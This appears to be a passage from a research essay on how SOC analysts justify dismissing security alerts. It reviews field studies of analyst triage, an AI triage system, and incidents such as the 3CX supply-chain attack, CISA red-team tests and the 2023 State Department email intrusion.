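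A rationalization can still be correct, since the script may really be the backup. The test is whether the analyst has good grounds for believing it. The analyst has to name a result that would defeat the explanation and that an intrusion would probably produce, and then look for it. A ransom note would be a poor choice, because someone quietly copying a database wouldn't leave one.

Klein's "premortem" may help analysts think of such a result. In it, members of a project team imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. An analyst could imagine learning next month that tonight's alert was the first sign of a theft, and ask what the investigators would wish someone had looked at. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method for project plans, so its use on alerts is untested.

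Writing the test down before doing the checks lets someone else review the decision. The practitioners interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* wanted reports that let a third party trace how the evidence led to the conclusion, especially when the conclusion was a false positive. They complained that reports often didn't document how the analyst had examined alternative explanations.

Tsegai and colleagues built a similar order into an AI triage system called AIDA. One agent must record a proposed decision before a second challenges it. A third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Earlier methods that let an agent review its own reasoning had worked badly. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. AIDA's separate judge corrected 31 and reversed none.

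AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five earlier methods. However, two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AIDA would handle harder cases, such as an intruder imitating a backup.

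### Whether a SOC can afford to check

A busy SOC can't phone an administrator about every alert. This is a serious objection, but it applies more to investigating everything than to checking explanations. Suppose the three checks cost 5 per alert (again, an invented number).

| Policy for the 200,000 alerts | Investigations | Missed intrusions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every alert | 200,000 | 0 | 10 million |
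| Dismiss if "We run scripts like this" is true, otherwise investigate | 20,300 | 600 | 61 million |
| Check every alert, and investigate those that fail | 20,890 | 10 | 3 million |

Trusting the familiar explanation avoids almost all investigations, but the intrusions it misses cost far more than it saves. Checking the explanation leads to only slightly more investigations than trusting it, and misses 590 fewer intrusions. With these figures, checking every alert is cheaper than investigating every alert as long as each check costs less than about 40.

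Software can compare hashes and look up change records, so the phone call takes the most staff time. One call could cover several runs of the same job if their scripts, accounts and destinations match. This saves time but delays some confirmations, and the delay may be acceptable for a routine report but not for a copy of the customer database.

Some SOCs will have no time for additional investigations, whatever the cost calculation shows. Checks can still help them decide which alerts to investigate. If the SOC in the example has time for 20,890 investigations, it will find about 104 of the 1,000 intrusions by choosing alerts at random and 990 by choosing the alerts that failed a check.

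Better triage may still give analysts more work. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so most of the extra alerts were attacks that the earlier methods would have missed.

Analysts will also have to decide some alerts without all the relevant facts. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* calls it unrealistic to expect a SOC always to have complete and current knowledge of every environment. Its checklist for reports therefore includes whether analysts obtained enough context and used it.

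If nobody has time to check an explanation, the SOC may still have to close the alert, but should record it as "not investigated" instead of "benign". A manager can then see how many alerts the SOC is closing for lack of time, and the next analyst won't treat the closure as evidence that the script was harmless.

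## Experiments on how analysts justify dismissing alerts

An analyst has good grounds for dismissing an alert after a check that could have disproved the local explanation for it. Three small studies of analysts at work suggest that they make such checks less often than they should. The analysts were usually right about harmless alerts, but many couldn't say why, and they hardly ever looked up whether an alert was as common as they believed. In the one study that measured missed attacks closely, junior analysts working in their usual way dismissed a third of the alerts caused by attacks. Most of the alerts came from rules, so the results apply only indirectly to vendor models.

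### Twelve analysts and six alerts from their own SOC

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. Four had been SOC analysts for less than six months and the others for up to three years, but most had worked in IT for more than ten years. The researchers picked six real cases that the SOC had handled some weeks earlier and confirmed the cause of each from the SOC's incident records and its asset database, which lists what each machine is for and who owns it.

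The analysts worked alone, with their normal tools, and had 30 minutes for all six cases. For each case they decided whether the alert was a true or a false positive, and wrote down why. The study uses "false positive" for any harmless alert, including benign triggers. Three researchers then judged the explanations. To count as valid, an explanation had to show that the analyst understood the cause or be useful to another analyst. "This is suspicious" didn't count, and neither did any explanation of a wrong verdict.

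Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those had a valid explanation. Another 35 had a wrong or vague explanation, and three had none.

| Case | Label | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct and validly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | True positive | 9 | 5 |
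| Windows connectivity checks | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic inside the network | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | True positive | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23, one more than the paper's overall count.

Dismissing all six alerts without reading them would have scored 48 out of 72, so a score of 60 is less impressive than it looks. The low number of valid explanations may also slightly understate what the analysts understood. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the cause but described it badly because they had little practice writing explanations.

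Many of the analysts complained of missing information. Nearly all of what they wanted, such as a machine's role or an address's owner, was in the logs or the asset database, but they had trouble finding it in the time available. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports a similar problem from fieldwork at another SOC, where the existing tools could look up single facts but did little to help analysts assemble evidence from several systems. The researchers built an AI assistant there that gathers the evidence and leaves the verdict to the analyst.

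The three best performers compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the asset database and searched for related events. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at the addresses or domain names in the alerts. One explanation from this group was "action was prevented, it is OK", but a blocked action can still come from an infected machine. Among the 12 participants, neither confidence nor years in IT reliably indicated the quality of the explanations.

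### The scheduled scan and the developer traffic

All 12 analysts correctly dismissed the alert about the vulnerability scan, and eight gave a valid explanation. Analysts could identify the scanner from its unique identifier and from the asset database. This local fact was written down and concerned the machine that had set off the alert, so an analyst who looked up the identifier would have noticed if it belonged to another machine. One of the four analysts who gave no valid explanation wrote "client access to the internet", which could describe almost anything on the network.

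The developer traffic was harmless because the SOC had an explicit rule permitting certain internal tests, but the logs did not include this information. Eleven analysts dismissed the alert, and only one gave a valid reason, which was "developer test". One of the three researchers thought this was too vague, but a colleague who knew the SOC accepted it. Some analysts said the traffic had felt normal.

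Another analyst explained the same alert as "download Ubuntu", a version of the Linux operating system. This was roughly true, but the SOC treats such software downloads as true positives because they can conceal malicious activity. Under that policy, the analyst's reason for dismissing the alert was a reason to escalate it. The dismissal was correct only because a permission the analyst did not mention happened to cover the traffic.

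Nobody else can check an analyst's feeling that traffic is normal, though the feeling may reflect something real. An analyst could also write "download Ubuntu" just as easily about a download that hid an attack. If a colleague later based an exception on either reason, it would cover the wrong thing.

A good explanation doesn't always settle the verdict either, because the analyst also needs to know how the SOC classifies that cause. In the PowerShell case, one of the best performers concluded from the name of a hacking tool and a strange username that the script came from a penetration test. If so, the Illinois center would have set the alert aside as a benign trigger, but this SOC counted it as a true positive.

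### One case with two labels

Windows checks whether a computer is online by contacting a Microsoft address that contains "msftconnecttest". In the fourth case, this traffic came from an internal load balancer, a device that spreads incoming requests across several servers. The load balancer produced 31,518 such events in 24 hours, about one every three seconds. Moosmann and colleagues label the case a trivial false positive in their list and score it that way throughout. However, they write in a footnote that the traffic was of a legitimate type but that this machine should never have produced it, and they call the case "a true alarm".

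If the footnote's label is right and the original is wrong, the nine analysts who dismissed the alert were wrong and the three who escalated it were right, so the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54. The error rate among dismissals changes much more. Of the 45 dismissals, four (9%) were mistakes under the original label, compared with 13 (29%) under the footnote's.

The two explanations that the researchers accepted for this case would also turn out to justify a mistake. Any Windows administrator can recognize the Microsoft address, and a vendor could easily build that general knowledge into a product. The local fact, that a load balancer has no reason to send this traffic, was grounds for escalating. The analysts would have dismissed the alert based on something true of Windows computers in general while overlooking what kind of machine this was.

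Three analysts escalated this case. One of them gave four valid explanations, more than anyone else, and got every other case right. Under the footnote's label, that analyst would have the only perfect score. But the other two were among the three weakest performers, so escalating the case did not by itself show insight.

A true alarm isn't necessarily an intrusion. The load balancer may have been misconfigured, and dismissing the alert would then have left that fault in place but done no other harm. The paper does not specify whether the cause was a misconfiguration or an intrusion.

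### Alerts that analysts remember as common

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), five junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands thought aloud while investigating alerts. They were master's students in cybersecurity who had interned there for about three months. The SOC used two widely known sets of written rules, Suricata for network traffic and Sigma for logs.

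Real attacks were too rare at this SOC to wait for, so the researchers took recorded traffic from ten malware attacks, changed the times and addresses to match a customer's network, and replayed it into a copy of the SOC's system. This produced 22 attack alerts, which they mixed with 178 harmless ones from the same network. Two analysts investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations.

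The analysts looked at the behavior of the customer's machine in 97% of investigations. They considered other alerts, either earlier ones of the same type or different ones from around the same time, in only 48%. In 22% they drew on memory for this, often remarking that the alert was common. One analyst said of an alert for repeated password guessing, "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often." But in all 400 investigations, Kersten and colleagues saw an analyst search the SIEM only once for how often an alert had fired before.

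The analysts were probably right that many of the alerts were common, since more than half of the 200 concerned scans. But remembering similar alerts mostly means remembering having dismissed them, and after three months at the SOC the analysts couldn't remember far back. The analysts relied on memory about as often for attack alerts (10 of 44 investigations) as for harmless ones (77 of 356). This comparison is only suggestive, because with the attack alerts they may sometimes have been recalling other alerts from the same attack.

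Not all quick dismissals were careless. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, an analyst cited the code "404", which means that a web server had replied that the requested page did not exist. Other analysts went straight to the connection log to see whether the machine under attack had answered. Either check takes seconds, and its result could have counted against dismissal, so a dismissal based on it is not a rationalization. A 404 or a missing reply shows that the attempt failed, but not why a machine inside the network was requesting a suspicious page.

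The analysts also investigated attack alerts more thoroughly, typically making eight separate inquiries, compared with four for a harmless alert. Kersten and colleagues do not report how many of the 400 verdicts were correct.

### A structured process and what it changed

An earlier experiment at the same SOC does report the errors, apparently with the same 200 alerts. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior analysts to write down what a Tier 1 analyst should find out before reaching a verdict. The result was 13 steps in four stages:

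1. Is the alert relevant, given how specific the rule is and what the SOC has agreed to monitor?
2. How often has this alert fired before, with what outcome, and what other alerts surround it?
3. What do the logs show about the machine and its behavior before and after?
4. Is there evidence of an attack, and did it succeed?

The process specifies what analysts should look for and leaves the verdict to them. Five junior analysts followed it and another five worked as they normally would, each judging 80 alerts. A more senior analyst had independently classified 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from attacks, and the researchers measured accuracy on those 50.

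| | Attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of working | 15 of 44 (34%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| Structured process | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |

Kersten and colleagues summarize the result as a 167% increase in the odds of a correct verdict, meaning the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of wrong ones. The analysts were right 82 times and wrong 18 times without the process, for odds of about 4.6, and right 92 times and wrong 8 times with it, for odds of 11.5. The odds were therefore 2.5 times as high with the process, or 2.67 times after adjusting for the type of alert, which is the 167% increase. The share of correct verdicts rose by only ten percentage points, but all of that gain came from attacks that the analysts would otherwise have dismissed.

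Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, as at the Illinois center. Someone who dismissed all 200 alerts would have been right 89% of the time. If the second group's error rates held for the full set, analysts working in their usual way would have been right about 91% of the time but would have missed a third of the attack alerts.

The analysts' written reasons show how some of the misses happened. One analyst dismissed an attack alert for BazarBackdoor, malware that gives an intruder remote access. The analyst's reason was that the connection contained only ten packets (the small units in which networks carry data), which was "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this alert. The researchers later learned that analysts used the figure for password-guessing alerts, so the analyst had applied a real local practice to an alert it didn't cover.

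Another attack alert was based on a JA3 hash, a fingerprint of the way a program opens an encrypted connection. Harmless and malicious programs can share a fingerprint, so these alerts are often wrong. The analysts knew this, and two dismissed the alert partly for that reason. Analysts who followed the process had to look at the surrounding alerts, and found that the same outside address had also set off the BazarBackdoor alert. One escalated it while remarking, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us." This analyst shared the belief of the colleagues who wrongly dismissed the alert, and past JA3 alerts supported that belief, but the analyst reached the right decision by checking this one further.

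The process did not stop analysts from misreading the evidence. One analyst escalated a harmless scan because its source looked untrustworthy, even though no machine had replied to it.

The size of the improvement is open to doubt, partly because the researchers did not assign analysts to the groups at random. The first five interns they recruited used the process and the next five did not. Those who used it also received extra training and had to fill in a worksheet for every alert, which may have made them more careful regardless of what the worksheet asked. Two people accounted for nine of the 15 misses in the other group. All the attacks involved malware, and the researchers did not measure whether the process took longer. The study reasonably suggests that junior analysts often miss available evidence, but it is less safe to expect misses to fall by two-thirds elsewhere.

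A second study in the 2025 paper tested software that prompts analysts to follow the same four stages and looks up an alert's history when they click on it. Four new interns used it on 18 of the earlier alerts. They considered other alerts in 89% of investigations, compared with 48% in the first study, and typically made 5.5 inquiries on an attack alert instead of eight. The paper again gives no error rates, so the tool may have made the analysts more thorough without making them more accurate.

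An alert's history can also mislead analysts. One intern looked up an alert, found that it had fired 142 times, and said, "Well, OK. That's a lot." It was one of the attack alerts. A high count doesn't show what caused the other 141 firings or whether this one resembles them.

Another intern found that an attacker's connection had failed, investigated a while longer, and then gave up. "So I don't really understand the attack," the intern said, but dismissed the alert because no connection had succeeded. The dismissal may well have been sound, since an analyst can have a good reason to think an alert needs no action without being able to say what caused it. Moosmann and colleagues asked for the cause, so some of the explanations they marked as invalid could have been of this sort.

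### Tacit skill or habit

When an analyst correctly dismisses an alert but can't explain why, they may be using a tacit skill, responding to real differences between harmless and hostile events that they can't describe. Sundaramurthy and colleagues believed experienced analysts do this. Or the analyst may dismiss whatever looks familiar, out of habit. Since most familiar alerts are harmless, this habit will usually give the right answer, and it will seem reliable until an attack also looks familiar.

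Moosmann and colleagues suspect that their analysts' verdicts came from intuition and experience, but allow that the analysts may have reasoned properly and failed to convey it. The analysts escalated 19 of the 24 times they saw a true positive, and only 5 of the 48 times they saw a false one. This difference is some evidence of skill, since a pure habit of dismissal could not produce it. The analysts also failed to explain 10 of their 19 correct escalations, so they had trouble explaining escalations as well as dismissals.

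In some of those escalations, though, the analysts may simply have been following the detector. Several justified escalating by repeating the alert's title, such as "Suspected Botnet", or by noting that the security software had called a tool malicious. An analyst with little skill could score well on these six cases by escalating alerts with alarming titles and dismissing those with familiar ones.

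The Dutch experiments provide stronger evidence for habit because the analysts sometimes stated their rules of thumb, such as "Below 50" and "JA3 is never interesting." Both of these rules led someone to dismiss an attack or would have done so without a further check. If the analysts had been tacitly picking up on the relevant differences, a list of things to look at should not have cut their misses so sharply. Three months is also a short time to develop a skill that analysts can't put into words, particularly when nobody tells them about wrongly dismissed alerts. None of the studies tested people who had watched one network for ten years, so the results are little evidence about them.

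Eleven analysts dismissed the alert on developer traffic, which was harmless. Skilled analysts and analysts acting out of habit would both dismiss a harmless alert, so neither this result nor further tests with harmless alerts could show which explanation is right.

*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that frequent false alarms might build skill by teaching analysts what normal activity looks like, so that abnormal activity stands out. The suggestion rests partly on Roden's experience as a university SOC analyst. It is plausible if analysts eventually find out which alerts were false, but those who only assume an alert was false will learn to see a quiet intruder's activity as normal.

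*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes an experiment that comes closer to a test. The researchers randomly assigned 51 people to see 50 alerts, of which either 50% or 86% were false. Each alert concerned a user who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time, and a written guide explained how to judge it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alerts they caught, although the 86% group should have dismissed more of them if people simply adjusted to the share of false alarms.

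That counts somewhat against the habit reading. But the typical participant finished in about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to form a habit. Those in the 86% group also saw only about seven real alarms each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The guide gave everyone the same context, and nobody was judging a network they knew, where a familiar explanation would come most easily.

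### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The experiment would need pairs of alerts that look equally familiar, where the usual explanation is true of only one. For example, the 2 a.m. PowerShell script might copy the database to the approved storage machine in one version and to a machine the company has never used in the other. The job name, account and hour would be the same in both. Each analyst would see one alert from each pair, chosen at random and mixed in with ordinary alerts.

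An analyst with tacit skill should escalate the altered version more often than the ordinary one, even if they give a poor reason, while one who relies on habit should escalate both equally often. The invented figures below show why the researchers would have to report results for the two versions separately.

| | Altered alerts escalated | Ordinary alerts escalated | Overall accuracy if 10 alerts in 1,000 are altered |
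|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | 80% | 10% | 89.9% |
| Habit | 10% | 10% | 89.2% |

A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would rate the two analysts about equally, even though one catches eight of the ten attacks and the other catches one.

The researchers could also vary the share of altered alerts at random, as Roden and Layman varied the share of false ones, but over weeks of normal work instead of minutes. If analysts dismiss a larger proportion of the altered alerts when these are rarer, habit is probably contributing. Including analysts from another SOC, who have similar training but don't know the network, would show how much of any skill depends on local knowledge. These analysts might do better on some pairs, because the familiar explanation would not occur to them.

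To test for rationalization, the analysts would write down after each verdict what finding would have changed their minds. An analyst with real but tacit skill might leave this blank and still tell the two versions of an alert apart. The researchers could then see whether analysts who can name such a finding also catch more of the altered alerts or are just better at writing. Moosmann and colleagues could not separate these two possibilities.

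Researchers have already done similar work. Kersten and colleagues replayed attacks into a copy of a SOC's system without endangering anyone, and Moosmann and colleagues used real cases whose causes the SOC had on record. Recruiting enough analysts would be harder. Five analysts in each group, or 12 in all, is too few to detect anything but a large difference. SOCs are reluctant to spare their staff, so several would probably have to run the same experiment together.

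To learn about vendor models, the researchers would also have to vary what the analysts are shown. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists received an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

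In a SOC, analysts would see the same event with the model's verdict, the local records, both or neither. The records might show, for example, that the database team runs a nightly backup to a named machine. If analysts who see the records dismiss more of the ordinary backup scripts and escalate more of the altered ones, local knowledge is correcting the model. If they dismiss more of both, they are using the records as an excuse.

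## Incidents and red-team tests in which local knowledge hid or exposed an intrusion

Researchers who run experiments know what caused each alert because they chose the alerts. Outside experiments, defenders usually learn the cause only after a breach or from a red team, meaning testers who attack an organization with its consent. At the phone software company 3CX and among its customers, familiarity with a program helped to hide an intrusion because staff wrongly explained away the alerts. At the US State Department, a rule built on local knowledge exposed an intrusion because staff investigated an alert they could easily have explained away. In other cases, staff had no local knowledge to use or no time to use it.

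Most of these alerts came from EDR products, which typically combine rules with machine-learning models. The State Department's came from a rule its own staff wrote. The cases are therefore better evidence about detection products in general than about vendor models.

### A phone application that customers trusted

3CX makes an application for phone calls over the internet. It has more than 600,000 customers, according to *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in MITRE's public catalog of attacks. Around March 22, 2023, SentinelOne's EDR product began to flag the application on some customers' computers.

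The customers discussed the alert on a forum and, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, soon decided it was a false positive caused by a glitch in SentinelOne's product. They created an exception so the application could keep running. More customers reported the same alert on Friday and the following Monday and Tuesday. One who had made the exception wrote, "I do not like defaulting to trust," and asked 3CX or SentinelOne to respond.

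3CX's support staff first joined the discussion a few minutes later. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, a customer suggested that 3CX settle the question directly with SentinelOne. The support representative replied that there were too many antivirus providers to call and invited customers to post their own findings.

Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email to The Register in which 3CX chief executive Nick Galea said the company had checked its application on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through scores of malware scanners. The scans came back clean, so 3CX considered the alert a false positive, which Galea said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet phone applications). According to ITPro's *Lazarus blamed for 3CX attack as byte-to-byte code match discovered*, 3CX ran the check on March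 22 and repeated it on March 29 with the same result.

The alert was correct. A 3CX employee had earlier downloaded a tampered copy of stock-trading software, which let intruders into the company. They reached the systems that build 3CX's application, and 3CX sent out their malware with its own product. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike, another security company, gave it the full details.

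The customers' beliefs about the program were mostly true. It was the 3CX application, they had installed it on purpose, and it came from their usual supplier with the supplier's digital signature. These facts were good evidence that the program wasn't an impostor. But they would also hold if someone had tampered with the application before 3CX signed it, so customers couldn't use them to distinguish a harmless update from a malicious one. Familiarity was weak evidence for the same reason that "We run scripts like this" was weak evidence about the 2 a.m. PowerShell command.

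The customers could also see that others had the same alert. Either a faulty detector or a tampered update would produce the same alert at many companies at once, but the customers may have taken it as confirmation of a glitch. Those in the forum discussion were all running the same version, 18.0 Update 7, which was a reason to check for changes in the application as well as in the detector.

3CX's check could have supported the alert, so the company's dismissal was not a pure rationalization. But a clean result was likely whether or not the alert was right, because scanners often miss new malware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alert had a 10% chance of being right, and that VirusTotal finds nothing in 99% of harmless applications and 90% of newly tampered ones. A clean result would lower the chance only to 9.2%. Repeating the check a week later adds little, since most of the scanners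 will return the same result unless their vendors have added detection for the malware.

The VirusTotal result deserved more attention because it included a clean verdict from SentinelOne's own scanner, although SentinelOne's product was flagging the application on customers' computers. An EDR product can monitor what a program does while it runs, whereas VirusTotal mainly examines the file, so both results could be accurate. The way to find out was to ask SentinelOne what behavior its product had detected.

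Only 3CX could compare the released application with a clean copy built from its source code on a separate machine. That comparison would have been a much better use of local knowledge than remembering that phone applications often set off alerts.

The security company Huntress found that the final part of the malware waited seven days before contacting any outside server, so customers who watched for problems during that week would have learned little about whether they were infected.

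Huntress sent customers 2,783 reports about a malicious file that 3CX had signed, but it did not automatically disconnect the affected computers because that might have cut off people's phones. Customers who could lose phone service over what looked like a glitch had a strong reason to prefer the harmless explanation. Removing the flagged version and using phones that didn't depend on it would have been inconvenient, but it would have given them time to get an answer from SentinelOne.

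### An unidentified server at a government organization

In August 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about two red-team tests it had run at the same time with similar methods. It tested two volunteer organizations, which it did not name. One was in the government services sector and the other was a water utility.

At the government organization, the EDR software raised alerts about the testers' activity. The testers could read SOC staff's email, so they could see that the alerts arrived and that nobody responded effectively. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that these alerts were rated low or medium severity and that thousands of false positives, some rated higher, obscured them.

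Staff did review alerts from one server that the red team had used. The server ran System Center Configuration Manager, Microsoft software for managing many computers from one place. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the staff could not identify the server's owner or function and marked an alert from it as a false positive, although the red team had caused the activity.

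The staff had no local knowledge to justify overriding the alert. They had looked for a local fact and failed to find it. That failure is almost no evidence that the activity was harmless, because an organization with poor records will fail to find a server's owner whether or not an intruder is using the server. The alert was still unresolved and should not have been labeled a false positive.

Someone in the organization presumably knew what the server did, but Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) quotes CISA as finding that SOC staff and system owners did not communicate with each other. The organization also had several SOCs with different EDR products, and staff in one could not see the others' tools. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that analysts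 lacked escalation procedures and had limited authority to act, so an analyst who suspected an intrusion might not have known whom to tell.

Knowing the server's function would also have given an analyst reason to treat the alert as more urgent, even if the chance of an intrusion had stayed the same. CISA recommends protecting systems of this kind as strictly as the servers that control an organization's accounts, because an intruder who takes over the management software may be able to reach many of the computers it manages.

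By the same reasoning, an analyst who doesn't know who owns a server has a reason to investigate sooner. Suppose a missed intrusion costs 10,000 on an ordinary server and 1,000,000 on one that manages the whole network, and that one in 20 unidentified servers is of that second kind. A missed intrusion on an unidentified server then costs 59,500 on average, almost six times the ordinary figure. If an investigation costs 50, it is worthwhile when the risk is above about 0.08%, compared with 0.5% for a server known to be ordinary.

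### Three workstations at a water utility

The water utility's EDR software raised only medium-severity alerts when three employees clicked malicious links from the testers, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The SOC cut the three workstations off from the network after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Staff then investigated, worked with the engineering team, and wiped and reinstalled the machines before returning them to their users.

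The alerts were correct, and the isolation ended the testers' access. To continue the test, CISA had to ask its contacts at the utility to run the testers' software on an ordinary machine. The SOC later isolated another computer between the business network and the systems that control the water plant. The testers still eventually gained full control of the network's accounts and could reach every employee's email. Although the utility had handled its first alerts well, it had other weaknesses, including passwords stored in plain text.

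WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits the result to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act quickly. WaterISAC is the water sector's own body for sharing security information, so it has some interest in a flattering explanation, but CISA's advice supports it. CISA wrote that filtering out normal business activity lets defenders "focus on genuine incidents." On this account, the utility's local knowledge helped mainly in advance, by keeping harmless alerts out of the queue.

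A comparison of two organizations can't establish that. The government organization had more SOCs, separate tools, less authority for its analysts and thousands of false positives, and any of these could explain much of the difference. Severity ratings probably don't explain much of it, since the utility's staff acted quickly on medium-severity alerts and the government organization's staff did not.

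Isolation also gave the utility's staff a third option besides dismissing the alert or declaring an intrusion. They didn't have to know within two minutes whether the employee had done something legitimate. If the alert had been false, they could have reconnected the workstation, and the employee would have lost some work. An analyst who can isolate a machine with little disruption has less need to decide at once whether a local explanation is true.

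Isolation works better for an employee's laptop than for some other systems. Disconnecting the server that manages a company's computers might halt updates everywhere, and disconnecting computers that ran the 3CX application could have cut off phone service. Where isolation is disruptive, analysts will feel more pressure to accept a convenient explanation, and the SOC needs a quick way to reach someone who knows the system.

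### A custom alert at the State Department

In June 2023, the State Department's SOC received an alert that it had some reason to dismiss. The alert came from a rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which the SOC had written to watch the department's Microsoft-hosted email. The rule used a log of access to messages in the department's mailboxes.

The rule relied on extensive local knowledge. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the SOC drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. Staff had listed the applications that opened mail on the department's systems, and they compared new activity with a baseline of each application's normal behavior. The board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, interviewed both the department and Microsoft.

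On June 16, an analyst saw several of these alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false positives before, though the board gives no count. The SOC rated the alert as moderate, investigated it, and contacted Microsoft the same day. By June 19, after working through a holiday weekend, the department had determined that an intruder had accessed six of its email accounts. It later found seven more.

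The intruders belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that several sources link to China. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and were using it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. They accessed the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had not detected the theft of the key or its use. The department's local knowledge therefore led staff to suspect activity that the vendor had let pass, rather than to override a vendor's verdict of "malicious".

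Several obvious checks would have supported a dismissal. The forged tokens made the intruders look like valid users. Some of their connections came from machines near their targets, probably to blend in, so a check of the user's location might have found nothing odd. The department's baseline was useful because it instead covered which applications opened the mailboxes and how they usually did so. After imitating part of the attack, CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log, which the department's rule relied on.

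The earlier false positives were not a good reason to ignore the new alert. With the costs used for the PowerShell example, where an investigation is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05%, even alerts from a rule that had been wrong 999 times in 1,000 would each be worth investigating. The SOC couldn't investigate every alert from a rule that fired thousands of times a day, but Big Yellow Taxi evidently fired rarely enough for the analysts to follow it up.

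Local knowledge helped again during the investigation. The staff quickly worked out from the affected mailboxes that the intruders were targeting people who supported the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing. An outside analyst with the same list might have taken much longer to see the connection.

But the department couldn't have explained the intrusion by itself, because only Microsoft could discover that someone was forging tokens with its key. Microsoft took ten days to do so. It first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, which are common methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days gathering victims' devices, which turned out to be a false lead. Even people who accept that an alert is real can settle too soon on a familiar explanation.

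Most of the other victims couldn't have written such a rule, because Microsoft supplied the log only with a more expensive license that few if any of them had bought. The board also heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The intruders first accessed the Commerce Department's data on June 6, but the department learned of the intrusion only when Microsoft told it on June 23. Commerce then couldn't examine the earlier activity, because Microsoft had not been keeping the detailed log for it. Commerce's staff may have known their mailboxes as well as State's staff knew theirs, but they had no record to compare with that knowledge.

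### Misses that had other causes

Accounts of these incidents often conflate several reasons for missing an attack, which call for different remedies. For example, a SOC that trains its analysts to question familiar explanations will gain little if its problem is that nobody reads the alerts.

In an incident that CISA described in 2025, intruders went unnoticed at a US agency for three weeks. The agency was not continuously reviewing its EDR alerts and overlooked one from an affected server, and it had no EDR software at all on one of its web servers. No analyst used local knowledge to dismiss an alert, so the incident isn't evidence against relying on such knowledge.

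Two earlier red-team advisories describe problems like those at the government organization in the 2026 test. In a 2023 test, which CISA wrote up in 2024, decentralized teams and bureaucracy hindered the defenders. One lesson in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a 2024 advisory about another organization, is that staff needed more institutional knowledge of their own systems. Defenders at these organizations needed to know more about their networks, which is the opposite of what the 3CX case might suggest.

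The best-known older case is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Security software had flagged the intruders' malware before the theft was over. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The statement does not establish whether the team based that decision on knowledge of Target's network, the number of other alerts, or a low opinion of the software.

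| Case | Why staff did not act on the alert | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 3CX's customers | The program was familiar and came from a trusted supplier | Learning what behavior SentinelOne had flagged |
| 3CX | Such alerts were common, and a weak check found nothing | Comparing the released file with a clean copy |
| Government organization, server alert | Staff could not identify the server's owner or function | An ownership record, or leaving the alert open |
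| Government organization, other alerts | Thousands of false positives and disconnected SOCs | Fewer false positives and shared tools |
| US agency, 2025 advisory | Nobody was reviewing alerts continuously | Regular review |
| Target | The team saw no need for immediate follow-up | Unclear without the team's reasons |

Only the first two rows describe staff using familiarity to explain what they saw, and that knowledge was not very local. Every 3CX customer knew that the application came from 3CX, and Galea's remark about alerts on phone applications would apply at any company that makes one. SentinelOne could have learned both facts without access to anyone's network.

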